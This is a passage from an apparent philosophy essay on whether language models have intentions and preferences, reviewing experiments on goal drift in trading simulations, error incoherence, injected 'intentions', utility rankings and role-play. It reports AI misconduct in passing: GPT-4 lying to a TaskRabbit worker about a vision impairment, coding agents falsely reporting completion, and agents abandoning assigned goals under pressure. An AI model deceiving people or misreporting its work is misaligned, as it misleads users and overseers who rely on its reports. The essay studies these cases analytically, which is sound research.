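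When a model has active features for two rhymes, both guide what it writes, although the line can end in only one of them. The model resembles Bratman's ambidextrous player, who aims at two targets without intending to hit either.

But the random draw matters less than Williams suggests. Developers can make the program always choose the most probable word. The poem would then end the same way every time, but the rival features would be as active as before. People also consider several options before they decide, so rival features at the start of a line don't show that the model never settles on one. A better test would track the features through the line to see whether the rivals fade, and whether the network suppresses one that researchers reactivate halfway through. The words already written also rule out some endings. For example, "habit" no longer fits after "His hunger was like a starving".

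### Keeping a goal under pressure

Researchers need a long task to test whether a model resists reconsideration. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage an investment fund in a simulation. The system prompt, the standing instructions given before the conversation, gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news of more profitable competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal.

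The researchers measured *goal drift*, the tendency to move away from the original goal, by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget spent in line with the goal, without pressure − the same share, under pressure

An agent that spends 80 per cent of its budget on suitable shares when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure has a drift of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt also told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore everything else.

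An agent could get a low score just by repeating its earlier trades. This is the problem of momentum again, and another experiment addresses it much as blocking a corridor does. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions later. The agent had to notice when the fund reached a certain value, then return to its original goal and sell its high-emission shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 quarters, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold. The other models also failed more often by not selling old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

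Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single text fragment repeated to the same length, most of the drift went away, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies itself will look committed to its goal as long as its past behaviour happens to serve that goal.

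Drift isn't always a failure of commitment either. The most effective messages appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. Bratman's account permits a person to reconsider a plan for a reason, such as learning that it harms pensioners. The drift score doesn't distinguish this kind of reconsideration from forgetting the goal.

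### Taking over from a weaker agent

Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it on models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models except GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, pursued the profit goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, and it drifted from its goal. They gave its transcript to a newer model, which ran the fund for ten more quarters with the instruction still to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, generally continued the drift. Models that reason in writing before they act resisted better, but of all the models tested, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to maximising profit. In a harder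 version, where the inherited transcript also included a 32-quarter detour towards the other goal, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently.

Most of the models that failed the harder version had correctly identified the goal. They put each quarter's new money into profitable companies but didn't sell the environmental shares they had inherited. This is a partial failure of the kind of control Bratman describes, because the goal governed each new decision but didn't lead the models to undo earlier ones that conflicted with it.

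Menon and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run, changing a fund's goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Because the old instruction no longer appeared anywhere in the text and only the record of past trades still pointed to profit, momentum explains this result at least as well as resistance to reconsideration does. A few trials in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited transcript depends heavily on the setting, so the trading results may not carry over to other tasks.

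Long tasks can go wrong without any competing goal. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items from a store of software, and a separate program checked the count. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.4, completed many tasks that required 50 items. With 100 items, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition. The failures the test records include duplicate submissions and false reports of completion. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished hasn't abandoned its goal, even by Cohen and Levesque's strict definition. A failure can be evidence against commitment only if it occurs while the agent still believes there is work to do.

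### Steady error or incoherence?

When an agent fails, it may be pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or it may not be pursuing anything consistently. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by repeating a task and splitting the error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. The share of the error that comes from variance is the *error-incoherence*. Suppose an agent should sell 100 shares, and we measure error by squaring the difference:

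| What the agent sells in repeated runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 or 100, equally often | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| 80 or 120, equally often | 0 | 400 | 100% |

An agent in the top row appears to have a different target. One in the bottom row is right on average but misses every time, and its failures resemble industrial accidents more than attempts to achieve a bad aim. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several runs makes errors less incoherent, as the arithmetic suggests. In the middle row, averaging pairs of runs would halve the variance to 200 and leave the bias unchanged, so the incoherent share would fall to a third. They also found that giving models more room to reason reduced incoherence.

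The title refers to researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's conjecture that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal describes their behavior less well. The trading simulation results don't fit a simple version of this conjecture, because the newer models kept to their goal better than GPT-4o mini did. However, the simulation covers only one kind of task.

The measure compares separate runs, so it doesn't capture an aspect of intention that occurs within a run, which is commitment. Suppose an agent decides at the start of each run to sell either 80 shares or 120, and sticks to that decision whatever happens. It gets the highest possible score for incoherence, yet in every run it does what it set out to do. The agent with two equally good parcel depots would also vary from run to run. Low incoherence doesn't establish commitment either, since an agent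 with a stable preference would make the same choice afresh every time. Researchers would have to measure how consistent an agent's steps are with each other in a single run, as well as how its results vary between runs.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

People can tell whether they did something by accident partly by comparing it with what they intended. Anthropic's researchers tested whether a language model does anything similar. They showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Before it could answer, they inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. They then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude typically replied that it was an accident, which was correct.

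A model could work this out by rereading the sentence and noticing that "bread" is an odd response. To test whether it also uses its earlier internal states, the researchers recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. They then added the resulting pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the filled-in answer, without changing the visible text. Opus 4.1 then said that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

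The researchers repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern made Opus 4.1 significantly less likely to call the word an accident, but only within a certain range of layers, slightly past the middle of the network. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and smaller in many other Claude models. Adding the pattern after the word, while the model read the question about it, did not have a similar effect. The researchers also compared the result with the effect of adding unrelated concepts, and checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the pattern had garbled its reading.

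These controls are good evidence that the model's answer depends on a state stored before the word appeared. It is less clear that this state is an intention. The researchers suggest that part of the network checks how likely the answer was, given the earlier activations. Those activations include the model's prediction of what it would say, and they call such predictions "intentions" because the program draws the model's words from them. But predicting one's own words is different from intending them. The shaking man in the signalling example might have predicted that he would shake. Inserting a "bread" pattern might also just make bread seem relevant to the conversation, so that the word no longer looks out of place.

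Still, the result bears on Anscombe's question "Why?". The model normally rejects the question, much as a person does by answering "I did not know I was doing that". With the pattern in place, it accepts the question and gives a reason. That reason can't be accurate, because the word came from the researchers. So a model may have some access to what it was about to say and still invent its reason for saying it.

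Even this limited access is unreliable. In a separate test, the researchers asked Opus 4.1 whether it noticed an inserted thought, and it detected and named the concept in only about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one. Insertions in this test worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network, but those in the test with filled-in words worked best in earlier layers, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. The remembered state in the "bread" experiment also covers only one word of one reply. No experiment of this kind has shown that a model remembers intending to finish a task.

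### A role in planning

According to Williams, the best evidence for planning comes from output features. A feature for rhyming with "grab it" activates features for suitable words, such as "rabbit", much as having a goal leads a person to think of ways to achieve it. The "rabbit" feature then shapes the words the model writes before "rabbit". The research on function vectors wasn't designed to find relations like these.

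In Bratman's account, intentions also help with planning by ruling out conflicting options. The couplet features do this less well, because "rabbit" and "habit" stay active at the same time. Since the features commit only weakly to one option, the case for planning is weaker too.

Language agents, which have tools and many turns to act, divide their tasks into subgoals much more openly. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common failure in this process. An agent that needs several facts to answer a question may keep searching for one it has already found. In a team of agents, one assigned to check results may reject answers that already meet the requirements. The survey calls this goal drift too, although here the agent holds to a subgoal too firmly. A person's intention to find a taxi to the airport normally lapses when a friend offers a lift, because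 the taxi was only a means of getting there. These agents persist with a subgoal without the link to the larger goal that makes persistence useful.

### Can a written plan be an intention?

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents often write a list of steps and then work through it. Such a list has several features that the internal candidates lack. It can cover hours of work, and it can contain a vague aim with detailed steps beneath it. It normally contains one plan rather than a weighted mixture of rival plans, and it stays the same until something rewrites it. If we consider the whole system (the network, its files and the program that runs it), the list looks like a good candidate for an intention.

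A model's written reasoning may not control its behaviour. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss the case in which GPT-4 told the TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment. Just before, it had written in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. They say that this appears to describe an intention to deceive, which the model then carried out. They conclude only that the model had something analogous to an intention, in pursuit of a goal that people had set. The reasoning came before the excuse, which supports their reading, but one case can't rule out that the model would have given the same excuse without it.

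The trading experiments give mixed evidence. At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what its goal was. Models that had drifted further were more likely to state a goal that differed from their instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so, and GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. Stated goals therefore tracked behavior, but the question came after the trades, so an agent could have inferred its goal from its own record. The results from Menon and colleagues give clearer reason for caution, because several models identified the right goal and still left the wrong shares in the fund. The inherited transcript influenced them more than the instruction at the top of it.

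We could test whether a written plan works as an intention by editing it. Suppose an agent's file says "collect the parcel from the northern depot", and the two depots are equally good. Between turns, we change only the word "northern" to "southern". If the agent now goes south, plans the rest of its route from there and turns down a slightly better offer at the northern depot, the text controls both its actions and its planning. If it still goes north, the file was only a report, and whatever commits the agent must be somewhere else, perhaps in the record of its earlier steps. The result may well differ between agents, and between the start and end of a long task, in which case the same written plan would be an intention in some systems and only a note in others.

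A sentence in a file does nothing until the network reads it, but that doesn't rule it out as an intention. The traveller's intention to fly home on Sunday also does very little while he is asleep, and it is still an intention because it guides him when the time comes.

### Stable enough to have a mind?

Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models act stably enough to have beliefs, desires and intentions. They reject the idea that producing text is too limited to count as acting, since a person who could act only through text could still have all three. They see coding agents as striking evidence, because these agents break a goal into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails.

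Goldstein and Levinstein's other evidence is weaker. In one study, GPT models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. ChatGPT-3 offered more if it had previously played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take such adjustments as a sign that the models can use game theory. But having played the other role doesn't change what the next responder will accept, so the adjustment could equally be the sort of sensitivity to context that makes models look unstable.

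They list three complications for agents:

- The user sets the agent's goal.
- The agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last.
- Its behaviour reflects a patchwork of influences from several stages of training and several layers of instructions, with no clear order among them.

Neither of the first two rules out intentions. An employee can intend to finish a report that a manager asked for, and an intention only has to last until its task is done. The patchwork is a bigger problem, as the trading experiments show. If small changes in wording determine whether an agent follows its instructions, a persuasive email or an old transcript, the agent has no settled plan for any of them to override.

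Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have minds. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation might produce a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires that stay stable until the conversation ends. It would then be unclear whether the intention belongs to the model or to something that exists only in the conversation. The second is that the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. This reply is risky because almost any answer can be described as an attempt to please someone. It needs a prediction that could fail, for instance that the model will change its answer if, and only if, it learns that the user wants a different one. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for tests of how well a model's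 plans survive changes to the prompt.

### Does a poem need an intention?

Whether AI models can have intentions matters in debates about art. The philosopher Claire Anscomb, who is not the Anscombe of *Intention*, argues that AI systems can't yet be artistically creative because they can't yet form intentions, and so can't apply skill and judgement to a task. Many philosophers use a similar argument to deny that an AI model could be the author of a work of art. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, by Williams, Rajcic, Søgaard and colleagues, challenges that argument. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for authorship and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models. They conclude that if AI models can't be authors, the reason is probably not a lack of intentions.

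Their conclusion is compatible with Williams's mixed verdict, because a work of art may not require every mark of intention. Writing a couplet requires a state that directs the line towards its ending and shapes the words on the way, and some models have one. That state doesn't need to resist reconsideration much, since a poet can switch from "rabbit" to "habit" halfway through without harming the couplet. A murder mystery requires more resistance, because its author has to choose the culprit early, plant clues for two hundred pages, and keep to that choice even when another character starts to seem more interesting.

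## Do a language model's preferences and intentions belong to the model?

A language model can write "I would rather save the child" or "I will finish the report tonight" without having that preference or intention, just as a novelist can write down a murderer's plans without sharing them. The preference or intention might be the model's or a character's, or the model might only be repeating the kind of sentence people have written before. Before asking whose preference it is, we need to know whether the model's choices are consistent, because if they changed with every rewording, there would be no preference to assign to anyone.

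### How consistent are the choices?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. They then looked for a utility function whose scores would reproduce the choices. In their model, the score of an outcome x has an average μ(x) and varies randomly around it with variance σ²(x), so that

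P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the parrot's average score is 1 point higher than a rival's and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

The larger the language model, the better such scores predicted its choices. The largest models' choices among three outcomes formed a circle less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for random choices. Some of the rankings were probably not what any developer wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues say it may deny such a preference if asked outright.

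Some models answered "A" to certain questions whichever outcome was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference between the outcomes. Their interpretation is convincing in one example, where GPT-4o always chose "A" between a car and $3,000 but consistently chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000. Counting such answers as an even split also made the scores fit the other choices better.

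*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test. Suppose a model chooses a over b 80 per cent of the time and b over c 70 per cent of the time. If its choices come from one ranking with the same kind of noise for every outcome, it should choose a over c at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model broke this rule more often than chance allows, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. This counts against a single ranking with uniform noise, but it is weaker evidence against the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. If a's score varies widely while those of b and c hardly vary, a model that ranks a highest can still choose b over c almost every time and a over c less often.

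A model's choices can also depend on wording. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking about a moral choice in several ways exposed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have hidden. Mazeika and colleagues had found GPT-4o's ranking stable across seven languages, typing errors and rephrased questions, but they did not vary the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five models compare 15 countries as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The questions included which country has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. The task significantly changed the choices in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons, where chance alone would give about 5 per cent. Greater ability did not make the choices more stable, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the smallest model was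 the least.

In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes, the broad order survived the change of task, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically shifted by a factor of 2.47. A small change in utility can have this effect. Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates from curves of the form

utility = a × ln(number of lives) + b

If a = 1 for both groups, raising b by 0.9 for one of them changes the exchange rate by a factor of 2.46. An exchange rate such as ten American lives for one Japanese life is therefore much less reliable than the finding that a model ranks one broad kind of outcome above another.

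Trhlik and colleagues told the models to reason within the task, so the shifts may reflect what suits a video script rather than what the model prefers. Similarly, a journalist can write a sober verdict for a newspaper and a livelier one for a video without changing their mind.

### Do the preferences affect the work?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But naming an outcome doesn't show that a model would act to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly.

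The researchers first measured seven models' preferences between policies and their preferences about whose lives to save, comparing people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. A single ranking predicted about 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the sponsor's offer.

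| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well or no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect improvement. The harmful causes did affect the models' work, though the models may not have taken the sponsor seriously. In the terms used here, the models had a preference, but it was not a goal in these tasks, because their writing was not organised to bring about the preferred outcome.

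The models' worse writing for harmful causes looks more like evidence of a goal, since worse work would make the harm less likely. But training against harmful requests may have made the models write worse whenever harmful words appear. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having the sponsor fund the harmful cause only if the entry *loses*. A model trying to prevent the harm should then write better, while one reacting to the words should still write worse.

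Preferences also predict some behavior better than others. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews other studies in which models' stated values differed substantially from those their choices revealed. A ranking from a questionnaire therefore predicts a model's answers to similar questions reasonably well, but is a poor guide to what the model will put effort into.

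### The author in the model

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) suggests why one network can express so many preferences. It learned from text written by people with incompatible views, so training doesn't push the network as a whole toward one view. But most documents have a single author, and working out what that author believes and wants helps predict how the document continues. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer these beliefs and desires, roughly and incompletely, and that the resulting internal states shape the text much as an author's own intentions would.

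To illustrate the claim, Andreas invented an encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling their authors, and it produced articles of all three kinds in roughly equal numbers. Halfway through an article, a linear probe could identify the kind of author from the network's activations with 98 per cent accuracy. If the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, this is about the highest accuracy possible, because one in sixteen articles by the third kind of author will start with five statements from the same set.

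Andreas also started the network from the average internal state for the first kind of author, and it then wrote as that author 89 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment that Andreas reviews, a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had one unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing this unit at a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. These states resemble Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations because they both describe an author and direct the writing.

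The author may not exist until the model has started to write. Suppose the model has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and the program then happens to draw the word "sentient". To continue sensibly, the model has to work out what else someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would say. That belief now constrains the rest of the text, even though no author held it before the word was drawn.

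On this account, beliefs and intentions belong to the authors that a model represents, and Andreas denies that the encyclopedia network as a whole intends to communicate. The experiments show that a network can represent an author's general outlook and write accordingly. But they provide little evidence of commitment, because they don't give the author a plan to keep when circumstances change.

### Is there an actor behind the character?

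In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then predict what it will say by asking what a helpful assistant would want, much as we understand a character in a novel, without supposing that anyone really has those wants. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, examines this proposal and gives a fitting example. Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine in its offices, and the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper could intend to do this, but the system had no way of doing it.

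The same network can also play characters with very different preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B make choices as various American politicians, its rankings depended on which politician it was playing. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13.

Shevlin objects that role-play normally requires a player, a problem that Shanahan and colleagues also recognised. An actor sounds angry on stage because the actor really intends to portray anger. If a language model has no mental states, something else must explain why its characters act so coherently. The model might work like the Surrealists' game "exquisite corpse", in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The story may make sense even though nobody planned it.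 Shevlin thinks this comparison suits models trained only to predict text, which tend to drift between voices. It suits commercial assistants less well, because further training has given them fairly stable characters that take in new information, use tools and cooperate with other systems. Shevlin therefore takes seriously the view that they have beliefs and desires in a limited sense.

The objection shows that something must maintain a character, but that something needn't be an actor with its own preferences. In the encyclopedia network, a state representing the kind of author was enough. A trained assistant, too, could have goals that guide what the whole system does without another agent behind them. Training on human preference judgements makes this more likely, because it strengthens whatever produced the assistant's answers, and may do so only while the network is playing that character.

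### Testing a preference across characters

Suppose developers train one copy of a language agent, in its usual character as an assistant, to favour the northern of two equally good depots, and leave another copy alone. They then have both copies collect parcels as other characters. If the preference belongs to the assistant, it should disappear when the character changes. If it belongs to the network, it should show up in the other characters too. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

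| Character | Untrained copy goes north | Trained copy, if the preference is the assistant's | Trained copy, if the preference is the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual assistant | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Courier with no favourite | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Courier who likes the south | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The untrained copy is important because characters can share a preference for their own reasons. Almost any character a model might play would prefer not to enter a burning building, so we learn nothing about the network when they agree on that. The agent should also run real errands instead of answering questions about depots, because the models' stated rankings had little effect on their writing. Researchers could then look for the state that sends the agent north and change it while the agent is playing another character. If the same change redirects every character, they all depend on that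 state.

A preference that belongs only to the assistant character could still be real. If a company always deploys the model as the same assistant, the preference will predict the product's behavior as long as the model stays in character. An intention could be tied even more closely to a character, since it only has to last until the task is finished. To test this, researchers could switch characters halfway through an errand and see whether the new one continues to the same destination.

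### Libraries and new names

Some researchers think that a language model has no preferences or intentions of its own, whatever character it plays. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which transmit what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop a version of this view that they call *bibliotechnism*, which holds that language models are cultural technologies with no beliefs, desires or intentions.

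An obvious difficulty is that language models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald reply that even new sentences can get their meaning from older ones. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the copier by accident, because a causal chain connects it to somebody who wrote about him. A machine that replaces the name in a sentence with another name might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps new, but meaningful. The words get their meanings from earlier texts, and the machine preserves the sentence's structure. A language model does something similar in a much more complicated way. It produces sensible text because it learned from sensible text, and would produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish.

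This is a good defence, and it also explains how a model could write "I intend to fly home on Sunday" without anyone intending to fly. But Lederman and Mahowald think new names are harder to explain. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe their life. It described "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety in revolutionary France and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but no earlier text used it for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular person.

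Lederman and Mahowald consider four places where a human intention might enter:

- People gave feedback during training. But models without this feedback can probably invent names too.
- The model's makers intended its words to have meaning, just as a thermometer's makers intend every reading to stand for a temperature. But another team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if the name referred to Robespierre in one copy and not in the other.
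- The user asked for a name. But the same request could come from a program that generates prompts at random.
- A reader understands the name. But if a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, a listener could learn something from it without the frog having used an English word.

Lederman and Mahowald consider the last option the most promising, though incomplete. The reply to the third is less convincing than the others, because anyone who doubts that models have intentions may also doubt that a name produced from a random prompt refers to anybody. Lederman and Mahowald themselves have some sympathy with the view that such names don't refer. They conclude only that new names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand these states.

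An experiment could strengthen this evidence. If GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre before inventing the name, an internal state representing Robespierre should control the biography that follows. Researchers could replace that state with one for Danton, as they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the earlier experiment, and leave the invented name unchanged. If Marion Starlight's biography then gave facts about Danton, the model's own state would be helping to determine whom the name stood for.

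### Sampling, choosing and borrowed meaning

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models can't be morally responsible for what they write, because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and recognise the action as its own. Such an agent needs *intrinsic intentionality*, which means its states are about things in a way that is meaningful to the agent itself. Keshet thinks a language model has only *derived intentionality*, which comes from the people who build and interpret it. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a colder room is faulty, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because the thought means something to that person.

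Keshet is right that sampling, the random draw that picks each fragment of text, doesn't amount to choosing. But removing the randomness wouldn't settle whether the model has intentions either. That depends on what happens before and after the draw. Someone faced with two equally good depots may toss a coin and stick with the result. The toss isn't a choice in any interesting sense, but the person is committed once they start planning around the result. A language agent could likewise commit to the northern depot by planning around it after a random draw produces the word "northern".

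The claim about borrowed meaning is harder to assess. Keshet relies partly on John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by formal rules isn't enough for understanding, and partly on the worry that a system trained only on text learns only how words relate to other words. Keshet also describes training as predicting existing text, without sampling. This is true of the first stage, but reinforcement learning gives the model feedback on answers it has sampled itself. On Shea's theory, this kind of feedback can give an internal state a function, and so a standard of success, without anyone interpreting it. A maze agent's state could be about the cheese in this way even if nobody looked at the network. Keshet could reply that the state still means nothing *to the agent*, but that adds a requirement, and Keshet gives no way to test whether a system meets it.

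Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Keshet replies that two systems with the same inputs and outputs may differ in whether their states mean anything to them. But most functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. Even if the table agent and the target agent took the same routes, a functionalist could say that only the target agent has a state with the role of a goal.

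Keshet also argues that a language model's reasoning is only statistical selection, even when it writes out several options and picks one. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term *redescription fallacy* for a closely related inference, that a model can't reason because all it does is predict the next fragment of text. They point out that later training gives models other objectives, and that a system's training objective doesn't fully describe what the system does. Shevlin similarly observes that we can describe a person's temperature sense in terms of nerve cells without showing that the person doesn't feel cold. These replies defeat the claim that a statistical description rules out intentions, but they don't show that language models have any.

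Keshet's most useful example is a model that says in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defends breaking them in another, with no way of reconciling the two. That would be good evidence that the model isn't committed to either position. But this evidence concerns how a system behaves over time, and the same objection might not apply to a language agent that kept a record of its positions and revised them when they conflicted.

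### Does a real agent need something at stake?

A bacterium swims towards sugar because it needs sugar to stay alive. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, take this as a model of real agency and set three conditions. An agent must produce or at least maintain itself as something separate from its surroundings. Its own needs must make some things good for it and others bad. And it must be the source of its interactions with the world, unlike a hospital patient whose nurse meets their needs. They argue that a language model such as ChatGPT, which they call a "library-that-talks", fails the first two conditions, because it doesn't keep itself in existence and nothing bad happens to it if it gets an answer wrong. It partly meets the third when developers give it memory, tools and the ability to act on its own output.

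Barandiaran and Almendros argue partly from the claim that a language model doesn't notice its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look. That claim is out of date, because coding agents now run tests and revise their plans when something fails. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the agent still has no reason of its own to care whether the tests pass.

The requirement that an agent have something at stake explains why sugar is good for the bacterium, whereas cheese doesn't seem to be good for a maze agent. It explains human intentions less directly, since people intend many things that don't help them survive and some that put them in danger. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore allow for a second kind of self-maintenance, in which a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through action. Someone who identifies as a philosopher, for example, has standards that come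 from keeping up that identity. This is plausible for people, but it weakens the case for excluding machines on principle, because the trading agents that copied their own past behaviour also had a pattern that kept itself going, even though they had nothing at stake in it.

Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that functionalists could comfortably count language models as agents. Functionalists and those who take the view from living systems would disagree about two copies of the same language agent that both plan to collect a parcel from the northern depot. Both keep to the plan, work out the remaining steps and ignore slightly better offers. One copy has to earn the money for its own computing and will be deleted if it runs out, while a company pays for the other's computing. A functionalist will say that both intend to collect the parcel, since the plan plays the same role in each. On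 the view from living systems, the first copy is at least closer to having an intention of its own, though it still doesn't build or repair itself as a bacterium does.

### What the dispute turns on

Both sides agree about what these two copies do but disagree about whether an intention needs a subject with something to lose, so no experiment on the copies could settle the question. Neither Bratman's account nor Williams's five marks of intention require such a subject. Keshet's argument instead assumes that a state must mean something to the system itself, and someone could accept this while denying that the system has to keep itself alive. Bibliotechnism needs only the claim that people's intentions explain everything meaningful in a model's text, so an invented name can count against it.

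Evidence can help more with the question of who or what has the preference. Even people who accept the functionalist view need to know whether a preference survives a change of character, affects which goals the system pursues, and depends on a state that researchers can find and alter. The answers may differ between preferences of the same model. For example, every character the model plays might share an aversion to harmful work, while a preference for one depot might disappear when the model stops playing the assistant.
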